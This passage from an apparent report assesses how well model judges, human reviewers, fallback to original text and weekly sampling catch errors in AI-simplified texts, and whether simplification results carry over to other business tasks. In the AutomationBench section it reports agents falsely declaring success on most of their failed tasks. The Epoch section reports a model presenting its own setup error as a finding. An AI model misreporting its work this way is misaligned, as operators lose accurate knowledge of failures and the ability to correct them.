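Splitting the task in two worked better, though it still missed most omissions. The software first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. A series of separate checks caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note.

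An insurer can improve on this for its standard clauses by having a lawyer write the list once. For the water damage clause, the list would state that notice is required, that it must be in writing, and when the 30-day period starts. A judge can then answer specific questions such as "Does the text require written notice?" Each letter about an individual claim would still need its own list, and the software may omit the crucial fact from it.

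### How many errors human reviewers miss

A person reviews whatever the software flags, and many companies treat that review as the final safeguard. Reviewers remove a lot of errors. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and these are easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong deadline.

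A closer parallel is an experiment by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), in which primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful for catching the errors that model judges handle worst.

A reviewer who catches both kinds equally often may still miss many of them. Fox and colleagues also collect published results for human reviewers. In one case, reviewers with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Detection rates for radiologists ranged from 42 to 92%.

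Reviewers who know they are looking for errors do fairly well. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched reports for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If the middle of each range is typical, they found about 87%, 77% and 70% of the planted errors, although some of the errors they logged may not have been planted. They raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports that had none planted.

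Editing machine translation is similar to checking simplifications, since both involve comparing a fluent text with its source. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), professional translators and experts in natural language processing corrected specialised translations.

| | Translators | NLP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 358 | 353 |
| Corrected | 194 (54%) | 255 (72%) |
| Changed but still wrong | 33 (9%) | 30 (8%) |
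| Left untouched | 131 (37%) | 68 (19%) |
| Correct items that the editor made wrong | 26 | 33 |

Together, the translators and experts corrected 63% of the faulty items. Subject knowledge may have helped the experts more than language skills helped the translators, which would be a reason for an insurer to use claims staff instead of copywriters as reviewers. But when they changed items that were already correct, translators made 35% of them wrong and experts 25%.

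Small trials can give a more favourable picture. The randomised trial *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students* found ten errors in 117 pieces of AI-written feedback, and instructors corrected most of the errors. The instructors had observed the students, so they didn't depend on a source document. A reviewer who has never met the customer can only compare the letter with the policy.

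*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, cites a far less favourable comparison from a vendor's preprint. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors, which is the explanation that suits the vendor, or the software counted faults that a clinician would accept.

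Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists marked 369 errors and omissions in AI-generated reports, but 80% of these were marked by only one of them. Some of this disagreement reflects personal style, but it also suggests that a second reviewer would find problems the first had missed.

### Designs that help reviewers

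A reviewer checking a letter against a 30-page policy must first find the relevant clause. In a study for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked a model's answers against long documents. When the software did not show which passages supported an answer, they often searched by keyword, which worked badly if the keyword was common. One participant said that highlighting sentences and linking them to parts of the answer helped a lot. For simplification, the equivalent is to show each plain sentence beside its source sentence and mark the numbers and conditions in both.

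Highlighting has risks. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlights helped people check a model's answers faster, but it also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. In *QE4PE* (2025), English-to-Italian translators who saw highlights on suspect words edited more than twice as much as those who saw none, whichever method had produced the highlights. The pattern was different for the other language pair. Some of the Italian group may have edited because they thought the highlights meant they should, and unnecessary edits can introduce errors.

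Warnings about omissions in particular can help reviewers. In a trial for *CARE: A Conformal Safety Layer for Medical Summarization* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the similarly named correction for model judges), three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without warnings. All three covered more of the true omissions with the warnings. Some of this improvement was automatic, because an omission counted as covered if the software had flagged it. But all three also marked more true omissions themselves, perhaps because the warnings reminded them to look. With three participants, this is only early evidence.

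Review can also undo some of the simplification. When Im and Färber had computer scientists edit simplified research summaries, the reading grade rose from 12.1 to 13.0. In one summary, an editor changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". A company that tells its reviewers to keep necessary technical terms, as this study did, should expect the text to become harder to read. It can ask reviewers to correct errors and leave accurate plain wording alone.

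### The park's reviews after checking

The theme park had 427 wrong outputs among its 42,654 simplified reviews. Its detector flagged 4,607 outputs, including 384 of the wrong ones, and missed the other 43. If the people checking the flagged outputs catch two thirds of the 384, close to the 63% in the translation study, they correct 256 and leave 128. With the 43 that the detector missed, 171 wrong outputs remain, or 0.4% of the total.

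The result depends on how well the reviewers work and what the park does with the flags. The table assumes one minute per review.

| What happens to the 4,607 flagged reviews | Wrong outputs left | Share of all outputs | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 427 | 1.0% | None |
| One reviewer catches a third of the errors | 299 | 0.7% | 77 hours |
| One reviewer catches two thirds | 171 | 0.4% | 77 hours |
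| Two reviewers each catch two thirds independently | 86 | 0.2% | 154 hours |
| The program restores the original reviews | 43 | 0.1% | None |

These figures assume that reviewers never introduce errors into a sound review. Eleven of every twelve flagged reviews are sound, so even a low rate of mistakes can add many errors. If the reviewer rewrites 5% of the sound ones and gets 30% of those changes wrong, roughly the rate among the translation editors, the total will rise by about 63 errors, from 171 to 234. The figure for two reviewers is also optimistic, because an error that one person finds hard to see is probably hard for the next person to see too.

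An error rate of 0.4% is far below the park's limit of 20%, which the model's output would have met without any checks. The insurer's limit after review is 0.1%, so the same process would not be good enough for the insurer's letters.

### Returning to the original

The method in the bottom row of the table leaves the fewest errors and needs no reviewers. Whenever a check fails, the program uses the original text instead of the simplified version. This removes every hidden error that the detector finds. It also covers refusals, format errors and outages, because the original is always available.

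The checks leave 4,607 reviews, or 11%, in their original wording, even though 4,223 of them had sound simplifications. This hardly matters for the park, but in radiology it would leave some patients who can't follow their reports without help, and the texts that fail the checks may well be the most difficult ones. A hospital could restore the original by default and send only the hardest reports to a clinician.

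The original wording is the contract, so the insurer could send the original clause with every letter, whether or not the plain version passes. Customers who notice a conflict can then rely on the clause, but an error in the plain version would still mislead those who read only that version.

### Checking a sample every week

None of these controls detects when a workflow has become worse since passing its acceptance test. To detect that, someone has to keep reading a random sample of finished outputs, including those that no check has flagged.

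A small sample is enough to reveal a large rise in the error rate. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.4% to 5% after the provider updates a model. If an employee reads 30 outputs a week, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, in the first week and 95% by the end of the second. Even at the old rate, there is an 11% chance of seeing an error in any given week, so one wrong output is a reason to read more before stopping the program.

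The same sample is nearly useless for detecting a slow decline. If the error rate doubles from 0.4 to 0.8%, the chance that a week's sample contains an error rises only from 11 to 21%, and the employee could read for months without noticing the change. Automatic counts can help. A sudden change in average length or in the share of refusals, flags or number mismatches often means that something in the workflow has changed, though it doesn't show whether the outputs have become less accurate.

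### The cost of review and the alternatives

Whether this is worth doing depends on what the company would do otherwise. Medical writers in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing* took an average of 165 minutes to write a plain-language abstract by hand. Starting from a draft by a tool built for the task, they took 98 minutes, or 41% less. With a draft from a general tool they took 115 minutes, but that saving could have been due to chance.

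Time savings on shorter texts are less reliable. Physicians in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* took an average of 54 seconds to correct an AI-drafted clinical summary, compared with an estimated 110 seconds to write one. The estimate was based on typing speed, and the AI drafts were also about a third shorter than human-written summaries. In simulations reported in *For the record*, editing a draft clinical note took 4.5 minutes on average.

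Reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients can use up the time the drafts save doctors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and did not consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to read.

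Newer research has not removed the concern. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors and tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). A simplified letter should take less correction, because simplifying requires only the source text, while a reply requires knowledge that may not be in the patient's message. An operator can still avoid wasted drafts by simplifying a text only when a reader asks for it.

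Simplifying all 42,654 of the park's reviews by hand, at two minutes each, would take 1,422 hours, while reading the flagged ones would take 77. But for the insurer's hundred policy clauses, the model would save hours at most, because a lawyer who has to check every clause anyway might need only a little longer to write the plain version.

Software with fixed rules is the other alternative. The editor in *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025) marks difficult words and complicated sentences, detects negations, and suggests simpler words. For that study, an educator simplified health texts using only the tool's suggestions. Staff still spend time choosing which suggestions to accept, but the word suggestions don't add invented statistics, and the tool doesn't refuse to process a complaint.

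A company can also let such rules run unattended. With rules that replace "liable" with "responsible" and "discovering" with "finding", the water damage clause becomes "The insurer shall not be responsible for loss arising from escape of water unless the insured gives written notice within thirty days of finding the damage." The clause keeps every condition but is nearly as hard to read as before. Rules can also go wrong when a word has two meanings. A rule that replaces "notice" with "see" would turn "written notice" into "written see".

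Such an error appears in every text that contains the phrase, so a tester will probably find it quickly and can fix it for good. A language model writes a much plainer sentence, but an error fixed in one letter can return in the next. The park has little reason to accept the clumsier text that the rules produce, but an insurer that can't afford to review its letters might reasonably prefer them.

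## Whether simplification results carry over to other business tasks

An insurer that uses fixed rules to simplify its letters may still want a language model to answer customers' questions, check claims or draft reports. Mboli and colleagues hoped their findings would apply to language-model applications generally, because these "all tend to behave in a similar way". This assumes that different models fail in similar ways, and that a model fails at other tasks much as it does at simplification.

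Models share many of their mistakes. Toloka, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, tested agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with software tools, on tasks governed by company policies. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different developers failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. A trial of one model can therefore reveal mistakes that its competitors would also make, but not how often they would make them. In the same test, Opus 4.7 cost $7.22 a task but scored lower than Fable 5, which cost $4.24.

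### What makes simplification unusual

The prompt contains everything a model needs to simplify a water damage clause in an insurance policy. If a customer asks whether their policy covers a burst pipe, the model has to find the right policy and clause, apply them to the facts, and notice if a fact is missing. Most simplified texts are also short, so they leave less room for error than a 40-page report. Simplification changes only the text, so a program can discard a bad result and restore the original. Money that an agent has paid to the wrong customer is harder to recover.

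Scoring is the only part that is harder for simplification than for other business tasks, because a clause has many good plain versions and annotators disagree about which details matter. By contrast, if an agent has to move a delivery to Tuesday, a program can check the calendar to see whether it succeeded.

Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built a test on this principle. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and gives the agent a typical office request. A program then checks the resulting data, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. The test has more than 600 tasks in six areas of business. In human resources, the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 43.33% of the tasks.

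Automatic scoring makes a large acceptance test practical. An insurer needs about two working weeks to read 1,500 letters, but a program can check 1,500 simulated appointments overnight once someone has built the simulation.

Agents can also report success when they have failed. The program in the Zapier test ignores agents' accounts of their own work. In one analysis of older models, Zapier found that agents had declared success in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. An operator who relied on those reports would have missed most of the failures. A simplified letter makes no claim about what the model has done, so even perfect results on letters can't show whether a model reports its work accurately.

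### What happens to the four failures

| Failure | What carries over | What depends on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Request failure | Expired keys, rate limits and outages | Whether the program can safely try again |
| Refusal | Filters and models that react to harmless text | How often it happens |
| Format error | Greetings, surplus text and answers cut short | How much harm an unusable answer does |
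| Hidden error | Fluent output with no outward sign of a mistake | The error rate, the cost, and whether there is a source to check against |

The results on failed requests carry over best to other business tasks, because these failures come from the connection rather than the writing. The remedy of retrying may not carry over. A program can request a simplified review three times without harm, but if the connection breaks after an agent has paid a claim and before the confirmation arrives, a second attempt may pay it again. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank's system ignores the repeat.

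Refusal rates carry over poorly to other tasks. Jordan found that models refuse to give instructions more often than they refuse to explain a topic, so a company that measures refusals when simplifying letters will probably underestimate them for a tool that writes safety instructions.

Format errors depend mostly on the program around the model, and a fixed output format helps with any task. But a payment amount needs stricter checks than a simplified review, because a wrong amount can take effect before anyone reads it.

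### Answers from memory and from documents

Hidden errors depend heavily on where the model gets its facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models on short factual questions that OpenAI's researchers chose to be hard for models to answer from memory. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

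The two models answered correctly about equally often, but when they didn't have the answer, one guessed and the other responded "I don't know". These models are more than a year old and the questions were unusually hard, so the rates can't be applied to an ordinary customer's question in late 2026. The difference still matters because a model almost never needs to say "I don't know" when it simplifies a clause, so a simplification test can't show whether it would guess when a customer asks something that the documents don't cover.

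Tests with supplied documents are closer to simplification, but their results vary widely with the grading. Box's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence* gives Fable 5 a score of 87% for drafting reports from spreadsheets and other documents, up from 81% for Opus 4.8. Box sells document storage and ran the test itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* reports that the same model scored 29.8% under strict grading on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 real-world prompts about PDF documents.

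The documents and questions differed, but strict grading alone could produce a gap of this size. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 87% of the time, independently, it meets all ten in 25% of reports (0.87¹⁰). In both scores, a missed calculation counts against the model as much as an invented figure, so neither is a hallucination rate. To learn how often a model invents things, an operator has to count inventions separately, on its own documents.

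Some experienced users think made-up information is no longer the main problem. After trying the model before its launch, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one person's impression, but tests of longer work give it some support.

### Whole pieces of work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether models could do its staff's jobs. Six leading models received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and it had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

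In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. But they say that if a person had submitted this work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

A second round in November tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular company's work.

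Many of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe were errors of judgement. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when it designed a graphic, but it included too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that closely resembles the problem with the Bard study. It had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Mboli and colleagues likewise treated a 25% failure rate, most of it probably due to the connection, as evidence about Bard. A simplification test would not reveal this weakness, because simplifying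 a text doesn't require the model to work out why an experiment failed.

Epoch's averages may make the models look less useful than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages therefore cover only work that models can't yet do reliably. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a narrow sample of office work.

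The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch.

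Even these projects are easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar tests and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect models to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests improve, but don't think a high score would mean a model could do a whole job.

Simplification is even more self-contained. In 2023, a system built on GPT-3.5 roughly matched trained writers on accuracy, yet three years later much stronger models fail most freelance projects. Success at simplification is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for longer work. Failure is more informative, because a model that omits the deadline when it rewords one clause will probably omit deadlines from a report that draws on 50 clauses.

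### When another program reads the simplified text

Mboli and colleagues warned that a wrong simplification could spoil any automated process that used it. Later experiments suggest that the next model in such a process may interpret even a good simplification less accurately than the original text.

*(Dis)improved?!* (Anschütz, Damaratskaya et al., 2025) compared models' performance on original and simplified texts, using six datasets and nine simplification systems in three languages. English-language models, including GPT-4o-mini, did significantly worse on the simplified texts. In the other languages, performance sometimes improved, depending on the task and the quality of the simplifier.

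Poor simplifiers could explain part of the drop, since a model can't find a fact that the simplifier has deleted. But the earlier paper *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) found a similar weakness with simplifications that people had written or matched to the originals. In some tests, models that sorted texts into categories changed their answers in more than 40% of cases, and GPT-3.5 was also affected. A changed answer isn't always worse, because the model may have been wrong about the original, but a reliable model should put two texts with the same meaning in the same category.

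Plain language doesn't seem to be inherently difficult for models. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested small models trained from scratch on either ordinary or simplified text. Training on simplified text did not significantly harm performance across a range of language tasks. One possible explanation for the other results is that most models have seen relatively little simplified text in training. If so, newer models may cope better, but the largest model in this experiment was tiny by commercial standards.

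The theme park planned to simplify its reviews and then have a second program sort them by subject of complaint. If that program sorted 95% of the original reviews correctly but only 90% of the simplified ones, simplifying first would lead to about 2,130 more of the 42,654 reviews being missorted, even if every simplification were faithful. The park can avoid this by sorting the originals and keeping the simplified versions for its managers to read. If it has to sort the simplified versions, the park should compare the final categories as well as the texts in its acceptance test.

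Asking for simple language can also make a model's answers less complete. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) found that when models defined a word with several meanings, they made clear that it had more than one less often if the prompt asked for simple language. This could matter to an insurer that adds a glossary to its letters. "Excess" usually means too much of something, but in a British insurance policy it is the part of a claim that the customer pays.

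Further training largely corrected the problem in a small Llama model, which then did better than larger models in every language tested. But it often replied in English to prompts in other languages, an error that a company using it would notice more easily than the original one.

### Two failures in business

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

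This was a hidden error, a fluent answer that contradicted the company's policy. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and the decision doesn't explain how the software worked. A simplification test on the policy page might have shown whether the software tended to drop the condition about travel. But the software could have simplified the page perfectly and still answered the question wrongly. Air Canada would have been more likely to find the error by asking the chatbot common customer questions and comparing the answers with the policy.

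The decision is also relevant to the advice to show readers the original beside the plain version. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. An insurer that prints the original clause under an incorrect plain version may still have to pay if other courts reason the same way.

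Deloitte Australia failed in a different way. The Australian government paid the firm about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report, published in 2025, on the system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

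Deloitte didn't say that the model had caused the errors, but invented references are typical of a model writing from memory. A simplification test would almost certainly have missed this problem, because rewording a paragraph doesn't require new references. Looking up each cited work would have revealed it, but Deloitte's reviewers didn't catch it, just as clinicians and translators left errors in texts they had checked.

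### Surveys of company failures

Two incidents can't show how often companies run into such trouble, and the surveys that seem to measure this usually measure something else. The best-known figure, that 95% of companies' generative AI projects fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Project NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, which the report recommends.

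The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use, or about a quarter of those that ran a pilot. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that made no mistakes but saved little money would have counted as a failure, so the remaining 95% is not an error rate.

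Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) covers a newer survey of 101 technology and quality leaders at US companies, by the research firm HFS and QualiZeal. QualiZeal sells software testing, so it benefits if businesses think they test too little. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 57% could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

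Among surveyed companies already running AI in production, 37% (about 21 companies) had no named function accountable for its quality. The survey doesn't show that their systems fail more often than those of other companies, and some of these companies may not know how often their systems fail.
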